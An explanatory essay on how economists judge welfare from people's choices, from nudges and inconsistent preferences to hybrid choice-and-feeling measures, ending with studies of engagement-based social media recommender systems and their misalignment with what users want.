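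Thaler and Sunstein's best-known example is a cafeteria whose customers tend to take whatever is at the front of the counter. The director has to put something there, so she can't avoid influencing them. She also can't give them what they would have chosen on their own, because what they choose depends on where she puts the food. They conclude that she should arrange the counter however she thinks will make her customers best off.

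Infante and colleagues see a problem with combining this argument with the standard "as judged by themselves." If the customers have no settled preference between cake and fruit, the director can't find one by imagining them with better information and more willpower. They already know what cake and fruit are. A customer with unlimited cognitive abilities could work out the calories instantly, but he couldn't calculate how much he should care about them.

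According to Infante and colleagues, economists who correct preferences in this way picture an inner rational agent inside each person, whose choices would be perfectly consistent. On this view, a psychological shell of moods, habits and lapses of attention distorts the agent's decisions, and economists try to remove the shell to find the person's true preferences. Infante and colleagues object that psychology gives no reason to believe in such an agent, and that economists don't try to explain how it would think. People form their preferences through the very processes assigned to the supposed shell, such as noticing, remembering and imagining.

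Bernheim also illustrates how economists could predict choices perfectly without knowing which part of their model is the true preference and which part is the distortion. In his example, economists know that people look at the options that score high enough on one quality, then take the one that scores highest on another. One economist thinks the first quality is how much people like an option and the second is how noticeable it is. Her colleague thinks it is the other way around. They predict exactly the same choices but disagree about what is good for people.

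The objection doesn't apply to every correction. Infante and colleagues accept that a household makes a mistake if it pays more than it has to for the same electricity, because the tariffs can be ranked by price regardless of how anyone sees them. They think there is no such ranking for a mug or a snack, and they seem right about the mug. The students knew what a mug was, and neither valuation, $3.12 or $7.12, rests on a false belief. The snack is less clear, because someone who orders chocolate while hungry may be wrong about what he will want next week. We can correct that error if we know what he will want then, without assuming an inner agent.

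The philosopher Daniel Hausman supports using corrected preferences to measure welfare but has doubts about nudges. Replying to the criticism in *On the Econ within*, Hausman (2016) questions three charges: that corrected preferences have no basis in psychology, that economists have little evidence about them, and that policy should help people choose instead of satisfying these preferences. He gives the example of a woman who cares about her health, knows that sugar binges are bad for it, and regrets each binge as soon as it ends. He thinks we can tell that she would choose fruit over cake if she were fully rational, without supposing that there is another chooser inside her. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) answer in *‘On the Econ within’* that his reply implicitly relies on an inner rational agent.

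Hausman's reply is stronger if rationality means that a person's attitudes fit together, whatever process produced them. An economist can then notice that the woman's binges conflict with nearly everything else she wants without assuming that there is a perfectly rational agent inside her. But the woman could also make her attitudes consistent by caring less about her health and no longer regretting the cake, so consistency alone isn't enough to decide which attitudes she should give up. The case for fruit rests on how many of her other attitudes support it. When a student puts a price on a mug, the student's other attitudes may not support either valuation.

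Improving the conditions of a choice is better, where possible, than imagining what a perfect reasoner would do. Bernheim describes a man who knows little about finance and would save nothing for retirement. Advertisements showing happy retirees on cruise ships would get him to save 10 percent of his income without teaching him anything. Suppose he instead meets an adviser who explains the consequences clearly and recommends nothing. He then decides to save 8 percent, and says he would take 10 percent over zero if those were the only options. By his own informed judgment, the advertisements would make him better off than he would be without them. This still relies on the adviser being neutral, but a critic can check that by sitting in on the meeting.

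### Judging what people are free to choose

Sugden draws a more radical conclusion from the same evidence. If people have no consistent preferences behind their choices, economists shouldn't try to say which outcome is best for them. They can still ask what people are able to get if they want it. In a 2004 article, he called this standard the opportunity criterion.

In the simplest form of the criterion, one menu offers at least as much opportunity as another if it includes everything on the other. A cafeteria that adds fruit to a menu of cake and salad gives a customer more opportunity whether she is hungry or full, and whether or not she ever takes the fruit. Sugden doesn't have to decide whether her preferences when hungry or when full should count, because she is free to act on either.

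Sugden also showed that competitive markets do well by this standard even when people's preferences are incoherent. Sellers have a reason to offer whatever someone will pay for, even if the same customer wouldn't have paid for it yesterday. Bernheim and Rangel proved a related result using P*. If every choice counts, no rearrangement of a competitive market's outcome can give everyone something they unambiguously choose over what the market provided. This result can fail if economists ignore some choices, because the market outcome may reflect people's mistakes.

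Sugden later developed his view in a book that includes a version of the argument against the inner rational agent. Thoma (2020) calls the critique powerful, but someone can accept it and still think that the opportunity criterion leaves out too much. Suppose an electricity company adds a second tariff that costs more than the first at every level of use, but is so complicated that many customers think it is cheaper. Nobody has lost an option, so by the simple criterion the customers have at least as much opportunity as before. But those who switch will pay more for the same electricity, which Infante and colleagues, including Sugden himself, regard as a mistake.

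A defender can answer that an option is a real opportunity only if people can recognize it, and that a confusing second tariff hides the first. This amendment is reasonable, but a regulator who applies it has to decide when customers have misunderstood an offer, which is the same judgment Bernheim's test requires. Once she has made that judgment, she has grounds for saying both that the company obscured customers' options and that those who took the more expensive tariff are worse off.

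The simple criterion can also be as coarse as P*. It doesn't rank a menu of cake and salad against a menu of fruit alone, since neither includes the other. The cafeteria director has to put something at the front of the counter, but the criterion doesn't help her choose, because the menu is the same however she arranges the food. Sugden might regard this as a strength, since he doesn't think it's her job to decide what her customers should eat.

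### A smoker who wants to stop

A man who smokes at work, for example, can get through Monday by smoking, chewing nicotine gum or going without either. On Sunday evening, with no cigarettes nearby, he ranks gum first, going without second and smoking last. On Monday morning, standing next to colleagues who are smoking, he ranks smoking first, gum second and going without last.

If both days count, the only ranking P* gives is gum above going without. Giving him gum when he would otherwise have nothing makes him better off, but P* does not determine whether he is better off smoking or stopping. Bernheim and Rangel would exclude Monday. They argue that repeated use of an addictive drug disrupts the brain system that learns which sights and places predict a reward, so these cues make the drug seem more rewarding than it is. They would therefore rely on choices he makes away from the cues, such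 as commitments in advance. Without Monday, the ranking is complete, with smoking at the bottom.

This is a very broad idea of a misunderstanding, because the man may be able to describe exactly how the cigarette will taste and what it will do to his lungs, and still want it. The case for ignoring Monday's choice then depends on the disputed neuroscience of craving. Bernheim thinks the evidence justifies siding with the plan in cases of addiction, but not whenever people depart from a plan.

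Thaler and Sunstein's standard is what the man would choose with complete self-control. That comes close to assuming the answer, since self-control in this case means sticking to Sunday's plan. His other attitudes are better evidence. If he regrets most of the cigarettes he smokes, worries about his health and would put money at stake to make himself stop, then stopping fits much more of what he wants than smoking does. But a man who knows the risks, doesn't regret smoking and wouldn't pay anything to stop may think smoking is worth it.

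The opportunity criterion doesn't require a view about which day represents him. A ban on cigarettes takes away an option, so it counts as a loss even if he would have welcomed it on Sunday. Researchers offered smokers in the Philippines a savings account and told them they would lose the money in it if they failed a nicotine test. This case is harder to classify. The offer gives the man a new option, but he would accept it in order to make smoking on Monday more expensive. Someone who holds people responsible for their earlier decisions can regard accepting as a use of his freedom rather than a loss of it.

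| Standard | Savings account that he chooses to open | Ban on cigarettes |
|---|---|---|
| P*, counting both days | No verdict, even if it makes him stop | No verdict, even if it makes him stop |
| P*, ignoring choices made near cigarettes | Better off if it makes him stop | Better off if it makes him stop |
| Corrected preferences | Better off if it makes him stop, provided his other attitudes favor stopping | The same |
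| Opportunity | More opportunity when the bank makes the offer | Less opportunity |

A ban also affects people who would choose to smoke on Sunday as well as on Monday. P* ranks smoking above stopping for them, even if we ignore the choices they make near cigarettes. The savings account has the advantage that only smokers who want to stop have a reason to open one. But someone who doesn't open one may also want to stop. Some of the smokers in the Philippines who turned the account down may have expected to fail and lose their money.

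## Using choices to weigh experiences

A smoker may feel proud if he quits by putting his own savings at stake, but angry if a ban makes him quit, even though he gives up the same cigarettes either way. If those feelings matter to his welfare, an economist can't judge the ban by his willingness to stake his savings. She has to know how he would feel in each case and how much his pride or anger matters relative to everything else.

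Some economists deal with such cases by combining reports of feelings with choices. They ask people to rate an option in many respects, such as how guilty or how secure it would make them feel, and then use people's choices to estimate how much weight each respect carries. Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024) argue in *Welfare and the Act of Choosing* that this approach solves one problem with relying on reported well-being and another with relying on choice.

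### The aggregation problem

People have many feelings, of different kinds and at different times, and none of these feelings is a rule for adding up the rest. Bernheim and colleagues imagine a man named Norman whose well-being depends only on hunger and fatigue. On scales where higher is better, he is at 3 for hunger and 6 for fatigue. When a researcher asks how happy he is overall, he answers 4. When she asks how satisfied he is, he answers 5. Both answers are weighted averages:

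happiness = (2 × 3 + 1 × 6) / 3 = 4

satisfaction = (1 × 3 + 2 × 6) / 3 = 5

Norman associates the word "happy" with a full stomach and "satisfied" with having energy, so the researcher sets the weights by choosing which word to use. Suppose a new job would let him eat better but tire him out, moving his hunger rating to 5 and his fatigue rating to 4. His happiness would rise to about 4.7 and his satisfaction would fall to about 4.3. His answers don't show whether he should care about happiness or satisfaction.

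The formula for total utility doesn't help Norman, because it adds up ratings of single moments, and he needs the weights to rate even one moment. Kahneman assumed that the brain keeps a single running evaluation. Even if it does, a researcher who relies on happiness surveys would need a reason to think that this evaluation covers everything that matters to Norman, and that the wording of her survey leads him to report it and not something else.

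*Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* cites recent studies that typically find at least three distinguishable components in people's reports of well-being, although they share a common statistical core. This core suggests that the weight given to each component often makes little difference. The weights matter more for something like income, which predicts life satisfaction but not how happy people feel.

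### The non-comparability problem

Relying on choices avoids having to pick a word, but it fails when choosing itself causes guilt, pride or anxiety. Bernheim and colleagues take an example from a 2008 paper by Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin, in which Norma has to divide money between herself and a friend. She always divides it equally, because she can't bear to be responsible for leaving her friend with nothing. Secretly she wishes somebody else would decide and give her all of it.

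An official who follows Norma's choices will split the money equally on her behalf and make her worse off. The relation P* leads to the same mistake, because Norma never keeps everything when she could share, so P* ranks sharing above keeping everything.

The table compares Norma with a woman who really does prefer to share. The numbers are invented.

| | Shares equally | Keeps everything when she could have shared | Receives everything because someone else decided |
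|---|---|---|---|
| Norma | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| The generous woman | 5 | 3 | 3 |

Both women share whenever they can, so nobody can tell them apart by watching them choose. To state this generally, let U(X, x) be the utility of getting x from the menu X, and let x* be the option a person chooses from X. Now add any function W(X) that depends only on the menu:

Ũ(X, x) = U(X, x) + W(X)

For every other option x on the menu,

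Ũ(X, x*) − Ũ(X, x) = U(X, x*) − U(X, x) ≥ 0

W(X) cancels because both options come from the same menu, so a person with utility Ũ makes the same choices as a person with utility U. But if a policy replaces menu X with menu Y, the gain under Ũ differs from the gain under U by W(Y) − W(X), which could be any number. In the table, W is 0 for the menu with both options and −5 for the menu where Norma can only receive everything.

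Economists have tried to solve this problem by letting people choose whether to face a choice. If a man is indifferent between taking $2 and doing a task that would pay him $3, they infer that he would give up $1 to avoid making the decision. This method doesn't work for Norma. If she can hand the decision to someone she knows will give her everything, doing so is just another way of keeping everything, and she will feel just as guilty.

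Adding steps between a person's choice and its result might make her guilt fade, but Bernheim and colleagues prove that it doesn't reveal how she values simply being given each outcome. However many stages of choice a researcher observes, the choices are compatible with any such values. The researcher can get further by assuming that the earliest stage causes no feelings of its own, but can't test that assumption with the same choices.

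### Weights from imagined lives

In 2011 Britain's statistics office began asking people how satisfied they were with their lives, how worthwhile the things they did seemed, and how happy and how anxious they had felt the day before. Combining the four answers into a single index requires a weight for each. In *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2014) proposed estimating these weights from people's choices.

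They write utility as u(w), where w lists how a person's life rates on each of many aspects. For a small change in those ratings,

Δu ≈ (∂u/∂w₁) × Δw₁ + (∂u/∂w₂) × Δw₂ + …

Each aspect's weight is the derivative of utility with respect to that aspect, or the extra utility from one more point on it. Economists similarly use prices as weights when they add up apples and haircuts to measure a country's output. A sense of purpose has no market price, so Benjamin and colleagues had to find its weight another way.

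The researchers drew up a list of 136 aspects of life from works of philosophy, psychology and economics. The list includes happiness, life satisfaction, freedoms, achievements, morality, relationships and the well-being of other people. They then asked about 4,600 Americans to choose between pairs of imaginary options that differed on a few of these aspects. They varied at random which aspects differed and by how much, so they could estimate how much each one influenced the choices. If people would give up at most two points of happiness for one point of security, for example, security has twice the weight of happiness.

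Happiness, life satisfaction and health were among the aspects with the largest weights. But several aspects that surveys measure less often had weights at least as large:

- the family's well-being and happiness, and the quality of family relationships
- financial and physical security, and security about the future
- being moral and having a meaningful life
- freedom of choice, and the resources to make use of it

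When respondents voted between policies for the whole country, they also gave large weights to political rights and to compassion for the poor. Most of these results held across demographic groups and political orientations.

An index with these weights would respond to things people value that happiness surveys miss. However, some aspects overlap. Someone whose family is happier will probably be happier herself, so an index that includes both may count part of the gain twice. Including the family's well-being also leads to double counting when a government adds up the welfare of different people. If a mother's index includes her son's well-being and the son has his own index, the total counts his well-being twice.

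The weights also depend on people saying what they would really prefer. Benjamin and colleagues write that this assumption is "surely wrong," since people favor answers that sound good. They still think relying on people's answers is better than letting experts set the weights, and that calm answers to abstract questions may reflect people's values better than hurried decisions do. That seems reasonable, but somebody like Norma might feel guilty about putting her own happiness first even in an imaginary choice. Her answers would then exaggerate how much she would gain from a policy that helped her family at her expense.

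### Splitting money with a stranger

Bernheim and colleagues deal with guilt by making it one of the things people rate. They ran an online experiment in 2021 in which participants faced three kinds of situation:

- **Dictator games.** The participant chose between two ways of dividing money with a stranger, who had no say. In the first of seven games, the options were $2 for the participant and $0.50 for the partner, or $4 and nothing. In the fourth they were $2 each, or $4 and nothing. In the seventh they were $2 each, or $2.50 and nothing.
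- **Opt-out games.** The participant could play one of these games or take a payment of between $3 and $5 and leave. The partner would then never learn that there had been a decision to make.
- **Computer choices.** A computer picked one of the same divisions, and the partner knew that the participant was not responsible.

Participants knew that the researchers would draw some of these situations at random and pay out the money.

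The analysis had four steps. First, participants rated how much guilt, pride, financial satisfaction, fairness, unfairness, happiness and overall satisfaction each option gave them or would give them, at the time and after the study. They also rated the options they had turned down.

Second, the researchers used the choices in the dictator games to estimate a weight for each rating. Let D be the weighted sum of the differences in ratings between the fairer option and the other one. The model is

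probability of choosing the fairer option = 1 / (1 + e^(−D))

When D is 0, a participant is equally likely to choose either option. Third, the researchers applied the same weights to the ratings of the computer's choices. This let them measure how a participant fares when she has no say, which they couldn't do from her choices alone.

Fourth, they converted the totals into dollars. A situation is worth $4, for example, if its total is the same as when the computer gives the participant $4 and the partner nothing, without mentioning any alternative.

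### How people fared when the computer chose

The share of participants who chose the fairer option rose from 32 percent in the first game to 83 percent in the seventh. An official going by these choices would conclude that most people wanted the money shared in the later games.

But choosing selfishly was unpleasant. On average, participants valued taking $4 when they could have split the money equally at only $2.31. Across the seven games, they were $1.03 better off when the computer gave them the selfish division than when they chose it themselves (95 percent confidence interval $0.88 to $1.19). These differences are large, given that the most anyone could take was $4.

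They were also better off, by $0.37 ($0.24 to $0.50), when the computer picked the *fairer* division. This is surprising, because choosing to share should make people proud, and the participants did report more pride when they chose it themselves. A likely reason is that the computer usually didn't show the larger sum they could have had. In a version that did show it, the benefit for the fairer division fell to $0.17, which could be due to chance, while the benefit for the selfish division was still $0.76. This version is probably closer to most public policy, since people usually know what a government could have done instead.

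Participants' choices therefore exaggerated how much they would gain from having the computer pick the fairer division, by $0.80 on average in the main version. This doesn't mean that most of them were like Norma. Choosing an equal split over $4 was worth $4.34 to the average participant, and having the computer pick the equal split was generally worth more. Both are better than the $4 she would get from the computer's selfish division. An official who relied on choices would be right that the average participant does better with the equal split. But he would overstate how much better, and he would overstate the share of participants who do better with the fairer division by 7 to just over 15 percent, depending on the game.

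The opt-out games confirmed that people also have feelings about avoiding a choice. Participants valued the money less when they took it and left than when the computer gave it to them. The chance to leave also made the fairer option in the game worth $0.42 less. The usual method leaves out both effects because it estimates the value of playing from how much money people will accept to leave. In the game where the options were $2 for each player or $4 for one and nothing for the other, this method values playing at $4.11, while the hybrid method values it at $5.01. The usual method was too low by about the same amount in a second game, but the two methods agreed in a third.

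### Happiness as a summary

Happiness and satisfaction had the strongest relationships with choice. With all seven ratings in the model, going from the lowest to the highest rating raised the probability of choosing an option by 39 percentage points for satisfaction, 31 for happiness and 28 for financial satisfaction. But guilt still lowered the probability by 13 points and unfairness by 10. If happiness and satisfaction captured everything participants cared about, the guilt and unfairness ratings should have made no further difference.

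Imprecise happiness ratings don't seem to be the only reason the narrower feelings matter. When Bernheim and colleagues corrected for random error using each person's ratings from the previous game, the results hardly changed. The next table shows why happiness and satisfaction fall short by giving the weight of each narrower feeling relative to financial satisfaction, which counts as 1.

| | Weight in reported happiness | Weight in reported satisfaction | Weight in choices |
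|---|---|---|---|
| Guilt | −0.18 | −0.14 | −0.29 |
| Unfairness | −0.06 | −0.05 | −0.19 |
| Pride | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Fairness | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

People give feelings of guilt and unfairness less weight when they rate their happiness than when they choose. A researcher who relied on happiness ratings alone would therefore undervalue choosing the fairer division, which spares people those feelings.

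Bernheim and colleagues conclude that neither happiness nor satisfaction is a sufficient measure of welfare. This conclusion depends on taking the weights from people's choices. The experiment shows that people don't choose as if only happiness mattered, but it can't show that they are right to choose this way. A follower of Bentham could accept every number in the table and still argue that people worry too much about guilt when they choose.

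### Larger decisions

The sums in the experiment were small, so in 2025 the researchers surveyed people about more serious decisions. In one survey, they asked 482 people about raising the early-withdrawal penalty on retirement accounts from 10 to 30 percent to help savers control themselves. Forty-four percent thought the higher penalty would make them better off if they chose it themselves, but only 19 percent thought so if the government imposed it. They also expected to feel much angrier and more irritated if the government imposed it.

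In another survey, about a charity collector at the door, people expected to feel much guiltier if they decided not to answer than if they were out and saw the visit later on a doorbell camera. An economist who used their reluctance to open the door to estimate the benefit of banning collectors would mix up these two situations.

These surveys show that the problem probably arises outside the laboratory, but the researchers didn't use them to estimate weights or measure welfare. Some people may also have assumed that they would choose the higher penalty only if they needed it, which would make it look more useful in that scenario. Because of the focusing illusion, people may also overestimate how long they would stay angry about a rule they would seldom think about once it was in force.

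### When people mispredict their feelings

The weights are based on the feelings people expect, and those expectations are often wrong. Bernheim and colleagues answer that these mistakes don't distort the weights, because people choose according to what they expect. For example, if each point of anxiety is twice as bad for a woman as a point of pride is good, her choice between two jobs will reflect that ratio even if she mispredicts how anxious or proud each job would make her.

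| | Pride | Anxiety she expects | Anxiety she gets | Value she expects | Value she gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First job | 7 | 2 | 4 | 7 − 2 × 2 = 3 | 7 − 2 × 4 = −1 |
| Second job | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 − 2 × 1 = 2 | 4 − 2 × 1 = 2 |

She takes the first job and regrets it. If a researcher estimated her weights from the anxiety she actually felt, he would conclude that she accepted three extra points of anxiety for three extra points of pride, so anxiety matters no more to her than pride. If he instead uses the anxiety she expected, her choice is consistent with her true weights. After estimating those weights from enough such choices, he can apply them to what she actually felt and find that she would have been better off in the second job.

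The argument is sound, but a researcher who follows it needs a record of how things turned out as well as a forecast. Bernheim and colleagues found no sign of misprediction when they compared ratings from just before and just after a decision, but both sets included guesses about how participants would feel once the study was over. People might be right that they would feel guilty about taking $4 and wrong about how long the guilt would last. Research on forecasting suggests that misjudging how long a feeling will last is the more common error, and ratings from a single session can't reveal it.

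### When the choices are mistaken

Bernheim distinguishes direct judgments, about things people want for their own sake, from indirect judgments, about the means of getting them. He thinks research on people's mistakes casts doubt only on the indirect kind. If he is right, the hybrid approach uses choices where they are most reliable, because it requires knowing only what people thought they were choosing.

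The approach assumes that a person ultimately cares only about her feelings. Bernheim and colleagues accept that this excludes anything that never affects her experience, including what people say they would miss in Nozick's experience machine. Benjamin and colleagues can include such things because their list of aspects isn't limited to feelings.

Even direct judgments can vary with the occasion, as Bernheim himself argues. In the experiment, the weights were fairly stable. Weights estimated from the opt-out games predicted choices in the dictator games almost as well as weights estimated from the dictator games themselves, although financial satisfaction counted for more in the opt-out games. But both were short games about dividing a few dollars, and participants had no reason to be more tempted in one than in the other.

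The smoker's weights change from one day to the next. On Sunday evening his choices give a large weight to his health and to the regret he expects. On Monday they give more weight to the relief of a cigarette, even if he predicts the same relief and the same regret on both days. A researcher who pools the two days will get weights in between, which may not describe him on either day. To do better, she has to decide which day's choices should count, and she can't settle that from his ratings of how he feels.

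## AI trained on what people choose

Recommender systems select which posts or videos a person sees on a platform such as YouTube or X (formerly Twitter). They learn from the pooled choices of millions of people, many of whom, like the smoker, choose differently on different occasions. According to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*, X's users write about 400 million posts a day, but each user reads only a few hundred. X's system removes illegal posts, picks candidates from the rest, and ranks them into a feed.

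The ranking relies mainly on engagement, which means recorded behavior such as clicks, viewing time and return visits. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, summarize a workshop with staff from seven large platforms. The core of the ranking is typically a weighted sum of predictions:

score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + w₃ × P(repost) + …

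P(like) is the probability that this user will like this post. A machine-learning model estimates it from what she and similar users did with earlier posts, and the company sets the weights. Suppose a like has a weight of 1 and a reply 10. A post with a 10 percent chance of a like and a 1 percent chance of a reply scores 0.2. A post with a 2 percent chance of a like and a 5 percent chance of a reply scores 0.52, so it appears higher in the feed.

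This method relies on revealed preference, since it treats a person's engagement with a post as evidence that she wants to see it. By that standard it works well. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a roughly chronological feed in 2020, those users spent 20 percent less time on Facebook and 10 percent less on Instagram over the next three months. An economist who judged welfare by choice alone would conclude that the chronological feed made them worse off.

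### A platform with good intentions

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show that a platform can produce unsatisfying feeds even without a financial motive to hold people's attention. Critics often blame such feeds on advertising, since a company that sells attention profits when people stay too long. The researchers compare a platform to a host who kindly refills a guest's empty bowl of potato chips, without knowing whether the guest loves chips or is hoping somebody will take the bowl away.

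In their model, a person looks at a feed one item at a time, and two systems inside her control what she does.

- The impulsive system reacts to the item in front of her. With probability p, the item appeals to it and she goes straight on to the next one.
- The reflective system decides whether to stay whenever the impulsive system doesn't act. It gets an average value of v from each item until it has had enough, which happens after each item with probability 1 − q.
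- Each item also costs her W, the value of what she could have done with the time instead.

Kleinberg and his co-authors call p the moreishness of the content and q its span. They don't commit to a psychological explanation of the conflict, such as present bias.

A session has two phases. The first lasts until the reflective system has had enough, which takes 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each of these gives her a net gain of v − W. In the second phase she gets nothing more from the feed but can't leave until an item fails to appeal to the impulsive system. This takes another p/(1 − p) items on average, and each costs her W. Therefore, if she opens the feed at all,

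session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The reflective system also decides whether to open the feed in the first place. It does so only if the utility it expects isn't negative, so the condition for taking part is

(v − W)/(1 − q) ≥ pW/(1 − p)

Suppose v is 2 and W is 1. The platform starts with cooking clips and tries two changes. The first replaces them with celebrity gossip, which is more moreish. The second adds a wider range of dishes, which keeps her interested for longer.

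| | p | q | Items until she has had enough | Items after that | Session length | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking clips | 0.5 | 0.8 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| Celebrity gossip | 0.8 | 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| More varied cooking clips | 0.5 | 0.875 | 8 | 1 | 9 | 7 |

Both changes raise the session length from 6 to 9, but the varied cooking clips nearly double her utility, while the other change cuts it by three quarters. The platform in this model wants its users to be well off, and it would choose the cooking clips if it could observe the last column. But it observes only session length, so it can't tell the two changes apart. An independent browser plug-in that reordered the feed for her benefit would have the same problem if it could observe only her behavior.

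If the platform makes the gossip even more moreish, her sessions keep getting longer until p reaches 5/6, where she looks at 10 items on average and her utility is zero. If p rises further, she stops opening the feed. In the platform's records, engagement would rise steadily and then collapse, as when a heavy user suddenly deletes an app.

This warning depends on her foreseeing how the session will go. Suppose p is really 0.9 but she believes it is 0.8. She expects a utility of 1, opens the feed, stays for 14 items and ends up with −4. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that people estimate the value of a visit correctly, so their model leaves out such losses.

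### When engagement is a good guide

Making content more moreish doesn't always make the user worse off. Suppose the clips that appeal to impulse are also somewhat more enjoyable, so that v = 2 + 0.8p, with q still at 0.8. At p = 0 her utility is 5. At p = 0.5 it is 6, because the extra value of the items she wants outweighs the loss from staying slightly too long. A platform that maximized session length would raise p to about 0.9, where her utility falls to zero.

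Higher engagement can also leave a user worse off when the impulsive system plays no part. Someone who wants to mend a tap might watch five short videos worth 2 each, for a total gain of 5 × (2 − 1) = 5. If the platform instead offers ten rambling videos worth 1.3 each, she watches twice as many and gains only 10 × (1.3 − 1) = 3. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the most engaging content can fail to be the best for her only if it is more moreish, or if it has a longer span and a lower value per item.

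They also prove that if no available content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value, maximizing engagement comes close to maximizing utility. In their comparison, a host can safely keep refilling a bowl of salad. So revealed preference is sometimes a reasonable assumption for a feed, but the platform needs to know what kind of content it has, and it can't learn that from session lengths.

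The model also assumes that the reflective system's preferences are the person's real ones. Bernheim's doubts about always favoring the plan over the later choice apply here too, since someone who meant to watch five clips and watched nine may simply have enjoyed herself. Utility in the model also reflects what the reflective system values, which may differ from how the session feels.

### Time limits that people set for themselves

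In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) offered people a tool that locks them out of these apps. People would have no use for such a tool if their behavior on the apps simply revealed what they wanted. In 2020 the researchers recruited about 2,000 American adults and installed an app on their phones that recorded time spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

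A randomly chosen group could set a daily time limit for each app. Limits took effect the next day, and people usually couldn't override them immediately. Without being paid to, 78 percent set limits that restricted their use and kept them to the end of the experiment. The group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent, compared with people without the tool. On average, participants would give up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks.

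To measure habit, the researchers used another treatment, in which they paid people $2.50 for every hour by which they reduced their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day while the payments lasted. It was still 19 minutes a day lower in the three weeks after they stopped, and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that. Using the apps today evidently makes people use them more later, so a lapse of self-control also increases use on later days.

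Allcott and colleagues put the two results into an economic model and estimated that self-control problems account for 48 minutes a day, or 31 percent of use. The 22-minute figure comes directly from comparing two groups, while the 48-minute estimate also depends on assumptions about how habits fade and how demand responds. The participants were volunteers, and the surveys guided them to set limits that matched their stated ideal, so an ordinary settings menu would probably have had less effect. They also underestimated their future use by about 6 minutes a day, so people don't foresee their behavior quite as well as Kleinberg and colleagues assume.

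People can spend the same number of minutes watching for different reasons. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) report in a later policy brief, *Digital addiction*, that self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22 percent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 percent. A system that learns from viewing time alone cannot distinguish someone in the first group who loves a channel from someone in the second who can't stop watching it.

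The brief estimates the resulting loss of welfare at $4.62 per person over three weeks. The extra use of 48 minutes a day adds up to almost 17 hours, so the loss is less than 30 cents an hour. A loss this small makes sense if much of the extra time is nearly worth spending. The researchers stress that people can overuse a product and still benefit from it overall.

These dollar figures compare people's use with what they would choose in advance. They don't measure experienced utility. In the surveys, neither treatment produced a statistically significant change in happiness or life satisfaction, and the clearest improvements were in concentration. The experiment therefore shows that people's choices conflict with each other, but it provides much less evidence that the extra use feels bad.

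It also shows that behavior can reveal more than session length does. People also choose to set limits, and they do so when no video is playing.

### What people say they want to see

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested whether ranking a feed by engagement selects the posts users want to see. In February 2023, 806 Twitter users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten posts in their engagement-ranked feed and the ten most recent posts from accounts they followed. The users then rated the posts in random order and said whether they wanted to see posts like each one.

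Users rated posts in the engagement-ranked feed only slightly higher than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated its political posts lower, by 0.18 standard deviations. Twitter's own experiments had found that the engagement-ranked feed made people spend more time on the platform, so how people spent their time showed a much clearer preference for it than their ratings did.

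The engagement-ranked feed also contained angrier posts and more hostility toward political opponents. Readers reported feeling more anger, sadness and anxiety after reading its posts, but also more happiness. Which feed was better to read therefore depends on how one weighs these feelings.

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, compared people's feeds with their broader values. They asked 715 American users of X how much they cared about values such as tradition, caring for others and protecting nature, and used a language model to label the values that posts expressed. Posts from accounts that users followed tended to match the users' own values, with an average rank correlation of 0.30. The values that the ranking algorithm promoted among those posts had a slight negative correlation with the users'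 values, at −0.15.

The most likely explanation they found is the type of behavior the algorithm learns from. The table gives the correlation between users' own values and the values in the posts they reacted to.

| | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Likes | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Reposts | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Replies | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People like and repost what they agree with, but they often reply to argue. X's published code gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. A user who keeps replying to posts she finds offensive may therefore see more of them and reply to those too.

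Epstein and colleagues haven't tested this loop directly, and the figures on people's own engagement come from only 149 participants. Values this broad are also a loose guide to what someone wants to read, since a person who cares about protecting nature may open X to follow football. But the table is still useful for understanding revealed preference, because likes and replies are both choices, and they support different conclusions about what those people want.

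### Return visits, surveys and models of the user

One remedy is to give more weight to less impulsive behavior. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, the reflective system decides whether to open the feed, so the number of people who come back is a better indicator of their welfare than the length of their sessions. Cunningham and colleagues report two experiments consistent with this. When YouTube ranked sensational, tabloid-style videos lower, viewing time was down by 0.5 percent after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and exceeded a comparison group's. When Facebook removed its penalties on clickbait and similar material for some users, those users were more active a month later but less active two years later.

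However, return visits are a slow signal, and they can also be impulsive. More than 70 percent of participants in the digital addiction experiment often or always checked their phones as soon as they woke up. Some of them may open an app out of habit, without thinking, in which case frequent visits are ambiguous in the same way as long sessions.

Platforms can also survey their users. Surveys produce far less data than clicks, but Kleinberg and colleagues show how a few answers could help a platform interpret a large amount of behavior. In the earlier example, suppose people accurately report their utility after each session. For the celebrity gossip, it averages 1 however long they stayed, because the extra items are as likely to come after they have had enough as before. For the varied cooking clips, it averages about 1.7 after a session of three items and 7.4 after a session of ten. The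 platform can then treat longer sessions as a sign of higher utility for the cooking clips but not for the gossip.

Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used surveys about individual items to train models that predict how other people would answer. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between the predicted answers and the real ones. A correlation that low accounts for about 4 percent of the variation in answers, so the method is poor at predicting how a particular person would answer about a particular post.

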